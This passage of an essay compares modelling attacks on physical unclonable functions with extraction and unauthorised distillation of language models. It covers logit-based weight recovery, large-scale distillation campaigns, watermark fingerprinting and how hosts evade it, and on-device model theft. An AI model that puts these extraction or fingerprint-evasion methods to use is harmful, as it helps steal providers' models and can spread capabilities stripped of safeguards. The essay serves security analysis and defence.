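OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the researchers did not run the full recovery on the last three models, and they deleted the data from the attacks. In an earlier trial on GPT-2 Small, an open model with a nominal width of 768, the method gave a width of 757. Inspection showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

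For ada, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the layer has around 50 million weights. The attack recovered them accurately, but only up to an unknown mixing of the 1,024 internal numbers, which leaves about a million quantities undetermined. It recovered no other layer. In the open model LLaMA 7B, the corresponding layer has 131 million weights, less than 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the computation in those layers is not linear. The width is still commercially sensitive because it often correlates with a model's total size.

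*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reported the same weakness at about the same time but described it as mostly useful. The scores act as a signature of the model, so customers can use them to check whether a provider has changed the model. The paper argued that providers did not need to change their APIs.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers gave the probability only of the token the model produced, and no longer let users adjust token scores. Carlini and colleagues' 2024 attack does not work on such an interface.

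Ellis and colleagues tested what an outsider could still learn after the API changes. On 32 open models, they estimated the width with an average error of 23 per cent, and got it exactly right for four. By also timing the responses, they estimated the depth and total number of parameters of models with at least three billion parameters to within about 53 per cent on average, given an accurate width. Estimating the width to within 30 per cent took between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, and a typical run used about 400 billion. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that run would cost $400,000, whereas finding the exact width of ada had cost one dollar. The method recovers no weights, so the API changes blocked what the 2024 attack had achieved and left only an expensive estimate of size.

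### The distance to a frontier model

The experiments differ in what the attacker could see as much as in the size of the target.

| Target | Parameters | Information per answer | Pairs used | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-stage arbiter PUF, Rührmair and colleagues | 65 | One bit | 640 | Weights that predict 95% of responses |
| Largest yes-or-no logistic regression model, Tramèr and colleagues | 113 | One precise probability | 113 | All weights |
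| ReLU network with one hidden layer, Carlini and colleagues | 100,480 | One 64-bit number | About 3 million | All weights, to about nine decimal places |
| ReLU network with eight hidden layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 1,249,802 | Ten 64-bit numbers | About 600 per unit | Signs only |
| Synthetic transformer block, Zheng and colleagues | 1,049,088 | 256 numbers | 270,000 to 490,000 | All weights that affect the output, approximately |
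| Last layer of ada, Carlini and colleagues | About 50 million | Probabilities of five tokens | Under 20 million | The layer, up to an unknown mixing |

The PUF attack used about ten pairs per weight to get a clone that was 95 per cent accurate, and the attack on logistic regression used one pair per weight to get an exact copy. The attack on the transformer block used less than half a query per weight. An answer containing many precise numbers helps an attacker far more than a single bit does, and APIs for language models have moved towards returning less detail.

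The largest network in the table whose weights an attacker recovered in full is the transformer block, which has about a million parameters. A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be a million times larger. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks did not scale to production language models: size, smooth activation functions, components such as attention and normalisation, outputs of limited precision, and inputs made of tokens. By December 2026, Zheng and colleagues had dealt with the activation functions, the components and the limited precision, but only within a single block and with access to its complete output.

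Token inputs remain an obstacle. Most of the ReLU attacks change an input by a tiny amount to find where the output bends, and the method for transformer blocks also assumes the attacker can set every number in the input. A language model's user can only replace one token with another, which changes the input by a large amount. The model's depth is another obstacle, because an attacker who works through it layer by layer carries the errors from each layer into the next.

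Attackers fitted all 65 weights of the arbiter PUF at once to its responses to random challenges. Their search could not get stuck in a local optimum, so the PUF's discrete inputs did not protect it. An attacker could also fit a large network to a language model's answers, but many very different sets of weights would fit about equally well, and there is no reason to expect the search to find the original ones.

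## Training a new model on another model's answers

An outsider who can't recover a model's weights can still use its answers to train a different model. In distillation, a developer collects queries and the original model's answers to them, then adjusts the weights of a second model, called the student, to make those answers more probable. Attackers did much the same when they fitted the 65 weights of an arbiter PUF to recorded challenge-response pairs. Both are supervised learning, in which every training example includes the output that the learner should produce.

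Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation originally meant only matching the teacher's whole probability distribution over outputs. APIs don't reveal enough for that, so developers now train on text that a stronger model writes.

A PUF attacker's program is right half the time before it has seen any pairs, so any accuracy above 50 per cent comes from the pairs. A student, by contrast, is usually a capable language model before it sees any of the teacher's answers, so its final test score reflects both what it could already do and what the teacher added. The most informative experiments therefore test the same student with and without training on the teacher's answers. The student's developer also wants a useful model and, unlike the PUF attacker, doesn't need to convince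 a verifier.

### ChatGPT's imitators

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of training data. Most of the data came from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

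About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of factual knowledge and coding, the imitations did no better than their base models, and some did worse. Adding more data of the same kind didn't help.

The crowd workers had mostly been responding to style. In one example, both models answered a technical question with a confident overview and a tidy list of differences, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation's was completely wrong.

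Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers to factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the models' accuracy on such questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding data. The researchers argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the base models had, and that a training set a thousand times smaller than the original couldn't close that gap. Matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and much more varied collection of answers.

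### Learning from the working

The 2023 imitations learned from ordinary replies. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, work through a problem step by step in writing before they answer. This reasoning trace gives a student model many intermediate steps to learn from.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it also released student models that it had made by training existing Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, compares these models' scores and estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. That is more than 25 times the largest set Gudibande and colleagues used.

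| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four answer choices. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The 7-billion-weight student nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores more than 20 points lower on GPQA, where the smallest student does little better than guessing.

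These scores show how close the students came to R1, but not how much they gained. Epoch AI estimated the gain as the extra computation an ordinary model would have needed in its initial training to score as well. The increase was several-fold for GPQA and several orders of magnitude for MATH. Epoch AI found this large difference suspicious and warned against relying on individual benchmarks.

Abilities can also weaken as they pass from one student to the next. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on the answers of a 7-billion-weight model that had itself been trained on R1's answers. The teacher scored 72 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its student at most 52 per cent.

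*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports the comparison missing from the table above, in which the same 3-billion-weight Llama model was trained on reasoning traces from three commercial models and, separately, on questions with only their final answers.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
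| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training on the traces raised the score by about 50 points over training on final answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, the traces added between one and five points. The student's GSM8K score before this training was surprisingly low, since models of this size can usually solve a good share of such problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to work in steps and give the answer in the expected form, using arithmetic the student already knew.

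Reasoning traces also help student models that carry out tasks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's recorded sessions completed 41.5 per cent of the tasks in WebArena, a test of using websites. A student trained without the teacher's reasoning completed 33.6 per cent. When each piece of reasoning was cut off after 500 characters, the student completed only 31.0 per cent, perhaps because it learned to stop reasoning partway through.

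A stronger model is sometimes a worse teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 barely improved a very small student, and teachers from unfamiliar model families tended to produce worse students. No simple rule based on size or family predicted which teacher-student pairings would work.

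Different teachers also pass on different skills. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares student models with 0.6 billion weights that learned to summarise and classify articles. Students of a reasoning model wrote the best summaries, scoring 75.1, while students of a non-reasoning model of the same size summarised no better than an untrained student. A pipeline built around a much larger model produced the best classifier, which scored 66.3 against 55 to 58 for the others. On the 22 shortest articles, the students of the non-reasoning model were the most faithful to the text.

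A student model can learn one skill from its teacher and miss another, depending partly on its own size and training. PUF modelling attacks have no equivalent, because the chip has one behaviour and a learner with the right kind of function gets closer to it with every batch of pairs.

### The attacker's own data

Shafran and colleagues argued in 2023 that many published extraction attacks succeed mostly because of data the attacker already has. They tested this on two classifiers. One sorted small images into ten categories and was 95.54 per cent accurate, and the other judged how the sentences in a pair relate to each other and was 83.64 per cent accurate.

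The simplest attacker had a random subset of the classifier's training inputs, used the classifier to label them, and trained a copy on the labeled inputs.

| Share of the training inputs held by the attacker | Image copy | Sentence copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |

Shafran and colleagues then varied where the labels came from. The copies did almost equally well with the classifier's full probabilities, with its chosen category alone, and with the correct labels from the original dataset. They also learned no faster from the classifier's answers than from the correct labels. The researchers conclude that the classifier had served as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker could have bought elsewhere, possibly for less.

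Attackers without such data can query the classifier with unrelated inputs. This helped a lot when the attacker held only 1 per cent of the training inputs, but hardly at all with 50 per cent. The benefit also depended on the classifier's answers to unrelated inputs revealing something about the relevant ones. When Shafran and colleagues altered the classifiers to return consistent but false answers to unrelated inputs, most of the benefit disappeared, although the drop was smaller for sentences.

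They explain the effect with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin. The slope is the only unknown, and two points anywhere on the plane are enough to find it. If the boundary bends outside the region that matters, there are more unknowns, and an attacker who doesn't know where that region lies must use queries to find all of them.

A single linear boundary decides every response of an arbiter PUF, so the response to any random challenge helps an attacker predict all the others, and the attacker needs no data beforehand. In contrast, a language model's answers about cooking may be of very little help in predicting how it writes code. This is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' results, in which the student models improved on the questions that the training data covered and not on others.

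The experiment with different labels has no PUF counterpart either, because only the chip can supply its responses, whereas anyone can label a photograph of a dog by looking at it.

The experiment concerned classifiers, whose labels contain very little information. A worked solution contains much more, and *The Distillation Game* partly tests whether the argument still applies. If the teacher only supplied labels, the student should have learned about as much from questions with final answers as from the traces. This was nearly true on MATH but far from true on GSM8K.

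The cost comparison has changed too. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains that Zyphra prefers models to human experts as a source of training data because models are vastly cheaper and give much of the same quality. For a developer who needs a million worked solutions, a deployed model may well be the best labeller available. But it may be supplying only labels, and an open model that the developer runs itself could sometimes supply them instead.

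### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is roughly one query and its answer. In June, Anthropic wrote in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

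Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. It accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five.

| Company | Anthropic's statement | Period | Exchanges | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
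| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, cleaning and grading training data |
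| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Improving and grading training data |

Alibaba's figures from June and September cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The counts also include exchanges in which a laboratory allegedly used Claude to tidy or grade data it already had, which isn't imitation in the sense of a PUF attack.

Anthropic reports that in its own research, student models improved greatly at coding, tool use and reasoning after training on fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also found that a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges barely touched on those subjects. This would be an important exception to Gudibande and colleagues' findings, and reasoning skill plausibly carries over between subjects better than facts do. But the report gives no figures for this research,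 and Anthropic competes with the accused companies.

The US government made similar accusations that month in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

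At least one detail in the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later published updates under the same names, which might explain the list, but the agencies don't say so.

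China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. In at least one public example, the American company Thinking Machines Lab disclosed using data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the later training of its Inkling model, Asia Times reported in July. However, Kimi's weights are open, and Anthropic's complaint concerns collection without permission.

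The Associated Press (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to its request for comment on the advisory. Alibaba had not immediately responded to Reuters in June either. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published that month in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading companies. Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime as well.

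### How much the answers contributed

Lambert assessed the February figures soon after Anthropic published them. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated the other two laboratories' total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. The corresponding dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities, and he doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect on how far they trail the American ones.

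Leading American companies have around ten times as much computing power as many of their Chinese competitors. From patchy evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation could make a developer's computing power go several times further, which would narrow that gap without closing it. Part of the evidence was that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that saving as an upper limit, because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training.

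Both assessments predate Anthropic's September report. Its five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges. Under Lambert's assumption about their length, that would be roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens, about twelve times his earlier estimate. His judgement about DeepSeek relied on a number that Anthropic has since raised by a factor of 80. But more tokens don't bring a proportional gain. Lambert notes that answers from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers find hard to predict.

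Distillation also has trouble replacing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Lambert points out that the model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes distilled data as mostly a way to get a model started, with the big gains coming from reinforcement learning afterwards. A teacher model can still help at this stage by writing tasks and grading attempts, and Anthropic alleges that laboratories also used Claude for this.

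Others think distillation mattered more. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, an analysis from the American think tank Jamestown, calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models. The analysis relies on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, which are good evidence that researchers there worked hard on the method, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed to any commercial model.

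A White House memorandum from April 2026 took a position between these views, stating that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If he is right, the student's own training must have supplied part of the difference.

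Benchmarks can't separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation, as SCSP, another American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The report tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024, so the gap widened while the campaigns were supposedly under way, though it might have widened further without them. SCSP also cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts.

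The allegations support premise 4, that an outsider can clone a deployed model through its API, mainly by suggesting that condition (a), the ability to collect enough pairs, can be met. If the counts are even roughly right, a single competitor can collect over a hundred million exchanges in three months, even from a provider that sees every query. The accusers allege that the companies acquired capabilities, not that Qwen or Kimi agrees with Claude on most inputs, mistakes included, as a PUF clone agrees with its chip. The experiments support the claim that capabilities can be acquired this way for student models of up to 32 billion weights, on particular tests.

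Finding out whether this also happened to a large commercial model, and to what extent, would require training the same model twice, once with the collected answers and once without. Only the accused companies have the models and the data to do that. Anthropic could publish the research it mentions, with the number of exchanges and the student model's scores before and after. Outsiders would then have a first measurement of how much Claude's answers improve a student model that Anthropic chose, though Alibaba's engineers started from a different model and may have used the answers differently.

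## What is secret in a chip and what is secret in a deployed model

A PUF and a deployed model look similar as mathematical functions, but a bank that issues cards with PUFs and a company that sells a model's answers are protecting different things from attackers in different positions. These differences affect how easily someone can make a copy and how much the copy matters.

### What the owner is hiding

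The 65 weights of a 64-stage arbiter PUF come from random variation in manufacturing. Usually nobody has measured them, and they are useful only for imitating that one chip. The responses are useful only for comparison with the bank's list, and the bank only needs them to be unpredictable to everyone else.

A model's weights come from expensive training and sit in a file on the provider's servers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The weights are therefore a stored secret, which PUF designers wanted to avoid. The provider has the same problem guarding them that smartcard makers have with keys.

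The model's behaviour is valuable too, but the provider can't keep it secret because that is what it sells. A bank needs only a few responses from a card per transaction, so the card could refuse all other challenges and still work just as well. A model provider has to answer queries to earn money. It can limit how much output each customer receives, but every useful answer could also be used as a training example.

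Each card has its own delays, so an attacker who has imitated one card must collect another 640 pairs to imitate the next. A provider serves the same weights to all of a model's customers, so one good copy reproduces the product they all use.

### Who is holding it

Rührmair and colleagues describe physical access as part of the established attack model for PUFs, so the attacker may put the card on a bench and measure it at leisure. A PUF that answers a million challenges a second would return 151 million responses in about two and a half minutes. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba collected the same number of exchanges in three months, though an exchange contains far more information than a one-bit response. The bank would never learn that anyone had queried the card.

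A provider keeps the hardware and receives every request through an account, and Zhao and colleagues say this gives some inherent protection. They add that the interface is open to the general public and that thorough defences are hard to afford at scale.

Anthropic reports that it noticed MiniMax's alleged campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, whereas a bank has no comparable way to watch somebody model a card. Anthropic attributed the campaign to MiniMax using request metadata and signs in the network infrastructure, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

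The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for accounts with usage disproportionate to their subscription, and for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. They also want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their data, because a campaign spread across several of them is hard for any one to detect. Some intermediaries hide users' identities, so a provider may not know who is behind an account.

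Condition (a), that the attacker can collect enough pairs, is therefore harder to meet for a deployed model than for a PUF, though the alleged campaigns suggest that a determined competitor can still meet it.

### What a copy costs the owner

Cloning a PUF does almost all its damage once the clone is accurate enough to pass the verifier. Suppose a verifier asks for 256 bits and accepts up to 64 wrong ones, so that a genuine chip that gets 10 per cent wrong passes easily. If the errors are independent, a program that predicts 70 per cent of the bits correctly passes about 5 per cent of the time. One that predicts 80 per cent correctly passes about 98 per cent of the time, so further accuracy gains the attacker very little.

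Such a program threatens uses of PUFs beyond identification. In some protocols, two people use a PUF to agree on a secret key, and Rührmair and colleagues explain that an attacker who briefly held the PUF could later predict that key. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two bits and the receiver should learn only one, but a receiver who modelled the PUF before passing it on could learn both. The additive delay model also needs few logic gates, so a forger could build it into a fake smartcard that is very hard to tell from the original. The only protocols Rührmair and colleagues knew of that might withstand such a program were a few designed to remain secure even with a predictable PUF.

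A model, on the other hand, still works as well for its customers after somebody copies it. The provider loses money to the extent that customers switch or a competitor catches up sooner. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation considerably shortened the accused companies' development times and cut their training costs. That would hurt American providers even if every student model were worse than its teacher.

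The safety harm also varies in degree, but not necessarily in proportion to the commercial harm. A student model that writes badly might take few customers from Anthropic and still be a serious problem if it has learned dangerous biology and lacks Claude's safeguards.

The PUF is a closer precedent for models that control access. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, warn that a leaked face-authentication model could help attackers get past the check. If such a model leaks, its provider loses much the same thing as the bank does.

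### What the owner can do afterwards

Nobody can change a PUF's delays after manufacture, so the challenge-response pairs an attacker collects stay valid for the life of the chip, apart from a slow drift with age. Once an attacker can predict a card's responses, the bank has to cancel the card and issue another, and a new card of the same design is just as easy to model.

A provider has more options, since it can withdraw a model, replace it or change what the API returns. It can also ban accounts, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists as part of its routine response to misuse. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size would have left Alibaba with between 1.5 million and 15 million of its alleged 151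 million exchanges. The upper figure is close to the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to three companies in February, when it already called the campaigns industrial-scale. The estimate is Anthropic's own and probably can't cover campaigns that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

The provider can't retrieve pairs that have already been collected, and a student model trained on them keeps the abilities it learned. The pairs lose commercial value as newer models appear, which would explain why MiniMax's traffic moved so quickly to the new Claude. But dangerous abilities don't become obsolete in the same way, because a model that can help somebody build a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

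### Recognising a copied model

A bank that could tell a cloned card from the genuine one would refuse the clone. A model provider can't block a copied model this way, because someone else runs the copy and sells its answers. The provider can only look for evidence that the other model learned from its own.

One approach is to mark the teacher's text. A secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each step, and the teacher slightly favours green tokens. A student trained on the text picks up a weaker version of the same preference. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it *n* prompts and measures the share *g* of green tokens among its next tokens. If γ is the green fraction of the vocabulary, a model that never learned from the marked text should score close to γ. The probability that it scores *g* or higher by chance is at most

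exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)<sup>2</sup>)

With 1,000 prompts and half the vocabulary green, a measured green share of 55 per cent gives a bound of about 0.7 per cent. A share of 52 per cent gives a bound of 45 per cent, which is no evidence of copying.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound and notes that a mark strong enough for a student to absorb often makes the teacher's answers worse. Its method reduces this harm by using a stand-in for the unknown student to choose the tokens most likely to pass on the preference. With the teacher equally accurate on grade-school mathematics problems, the method lowered the test's average result from 0.09 to 0.01.

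Two other experiments also found that marks pass to students. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on marked reasoning traces did about as well as students trained on unmarked ones, so the mark helps detect copying but doesn't discourage it. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which concerns stolen weights, found that a student with 8 billion weights inherited the mark after training on 40,000 passages from a marked teacher. Students of an unmarked teacher set off slightly more false alarms than the 1 per cent the test allowed for, and the paper advises testing such students as controls.

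These methods often require the owner to mark the teacher in advance, as *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so they can't help with answers that a competitor collected before the marking began. A positive test also shows that the student learned from marked text, but not how its developer got that text. It may have come from conversations that users posted online, as it mostly did for the ChatGPT imitations of 2023.

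A developer who expects the test may also defeat it, so a mark is more likely to expose a careless copier than a determined one. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a developer can remove inherited watermarks completely while the student keeps what it learned. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, studied a dishonest host who has a model's weights and offers the model through an API. They tested ten schemes that identify a model from its replies to secret questions. The host escaped every check in eight schemes, 94 per cent of checks in the ninth and 65 per cent in the tenth, with little loss of quality.

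### Models on users' own devices

Many apps run a trained model on the user's phone, which lets the model work offline and keeps the user's data private. An attacker has the device in hand, as with a PUF, but the secret is a weights file, as with a model served through an API. Comparing the three cases therefore separates the effect of having the device from the effect of the kind of secret.

Nayan and colleagues searched about 210,000 Android app packages, mostly from 2020 to 2023, and found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They could extract 34 per cent of the distinct models, and 49 per cent of all copies, without any queries because the developers had not protected them. The unprotected share had kept rising despite growing awareness of the problem.

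Encrypted models were harder to extract. Nayan and colleagues tried to recover ten of them from running apps and didn't get one that was both complete and useful. The obstacles were mostly practical. For example, some apps resisted inspection, and others required a local bank account before running the model. Even an unprotected model isn't always useful to a thief, who has to work out what its inputs and outputs mean.

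Decryption time doesn't explain why developers leave models unencrypted, since a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds. Nayan and colleagues suspect that the available tools are too closely tied to particular vendors or software. But the phone must decrypt the model to run it, so encryption protects the file better in storage than in use. Nayan and colleagues list PUFs among the secure hardware that could protect models, presumably because a weak PUF can supply a key that the phone never has to store.

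Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* that shipping a model puts it outside the developer's control, but an attacker with access to the file may still be unable to recover a complete, reusable model. They treat watermarks as a way to prove ownership after the other protections have failed. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a tool that adds watermarks to models already inside apps. The tool succeeded on 81 per cent of the 403 apps tested.

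Large language models are harder to protect on a device. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an area whose contents even the device's owner can't inspect, but it is too small and slow for a whole model. Several published designs therefore keep only the steps that need little computation inside it and run the heavy calculations on an ordinary graphics chip, with the weights disguised.

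Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness common to several of these disguises and built close copies of the protected models. They also designed a stronger disguise, which on average reduced the copies' accuracy to what an attacker could reach by querying alone. They tested it only against their own attack, on models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and do not claim that it is secure in general. Each protected model was adapted from a public one, which gave the attacker a large head start.

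Even if the model were perfectly disguised, the device's owner could still query it unobserved. Nayan and colleagues doubt that such querying is practical on small devices, because it uses noticeable power and the defender might detect it. But they measured about 34 joules for one such attack, which is very little for a phone that its owner can plug in.

### Losing either secret without any pairs

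Opening a chip doesn't always destroy a PUF's secret. *Hybrid Side-Channel/Machine-Learning Attacks on PUFs* (Xu and Burleson, 2014) describes researchers who opened the package of a chip with a ring-oscillator PUF and measured its electromagnetic emissions. They determined the frequency of every oscillator, which let them model the whole PUF, without significantly affecting its structure. Keeping a ring-oscillator PUF's responses inside the device protects it from modelling attacks, but not from this kind of measurement. Xu and Burleson add that each known countermeasure addresses only some physical attacks.

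A thief who copied the bank's stored pairs or software models could also impersonate all the cards without touching any of them.

A thief who copies a model's weights file gets a functionally equivalent copy, the strictest kind, without having to learn anything from the model's answers. Nasery and colleagues mention that in 2024 an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It turned out to be a company's internal model that early-access users had received privately.

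The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, take up a terabyte. Copying that file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

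## Limiting what the interface gives away

An attacker who steals the weights file needs no query pairs, but any other attacker has to learn from what the interface returns. PUF designers and AI providers have both tried to return less, or to give answers that are harder to learn from. When this works, the attacker can't collect enough useful pairs, so condition (a) fails.

### Hashing a PUF's responses

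A controlled PUF can hash its responses so that only the hash leaves the chip. It first collects a long string of response bits and hashes them together, because an attacker could compute both possible hashes of a single bit. The chip can also hash each challenge before it reaches the PUF, so that outsiders can't choose the PUF's actual input.

Modelling attacks depend on being able to measure partial success. Logistic regression can improve its weights step by step because weights that reproduce 60 per cent of the recorded responses are measurably better than weights that reproduce 55 per cent. Hashing the responses removes that signal, since changing one bit of a hash's input changes about half of its output bits. Even weights that predicted 95 per cent of the raw bits would have only about a two in a million chance of getting every bit of a 256-bit response right. In every other case the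 predicted hash would look no closer to the real one than a random guess, so the attacker can't tell good weights from bad ones.

The protection relies on the hash being one-way, which cryptographers believe from long experience but have not proved. It also covers only the outer interface, not signals measured inside the chip.

Noise makes hashing harder, because a single changed bit would give the bank a completely different hash. If a tenth of the bits change from one reading to the next, as in Herder and colleagues' radio tag, the chance that all 256 stay the same is about two in a trillion. The chip therefore has to correct its errors before hashing, using extra data from the original measurement. That data reveals something about the response, so the response must be longer to compensate.

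A chip with room for error correction and a hash could usually run ordinary cryptography with a key from a weak PUF instead. Strong PUFs were most attractive for cheap tags, whose designers wanted a scheme that needed less circuitry.

### A cap on pairs, and cheaper disguises

*A Lockdown Technique to Prevent Machine Learning on PUFs for Lightweight Authentication* (Yu, Hiller and colleagues, 2016) leaves the responses readable and limits how many ever leave the chip. The chip answers a new challenge only with the server's implicit permission, so even an attacker who holds it gets only the pairs released during genuine identifications. The paper gives configurations for devices that must identify themselves ten times, a thousand times or a million times. One variant uses a weak PUF and, for a practical device lifetime, withstands even an attacker with unlimited computing power.

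How much a cap helps depends on how many pairs the best attack needs. If each identification released 256 pairs, an attacker could collect the 640 needed to model a plain 64-stage arbiter PUF in three identifications, but would need about 780 identifications to collect the 200,000 used against six XORed components. A designer who sets the cap from these numbers assumes that nobody will find an attack that needs fewer pairs, but researchers found such attacks on several designs in 2022.

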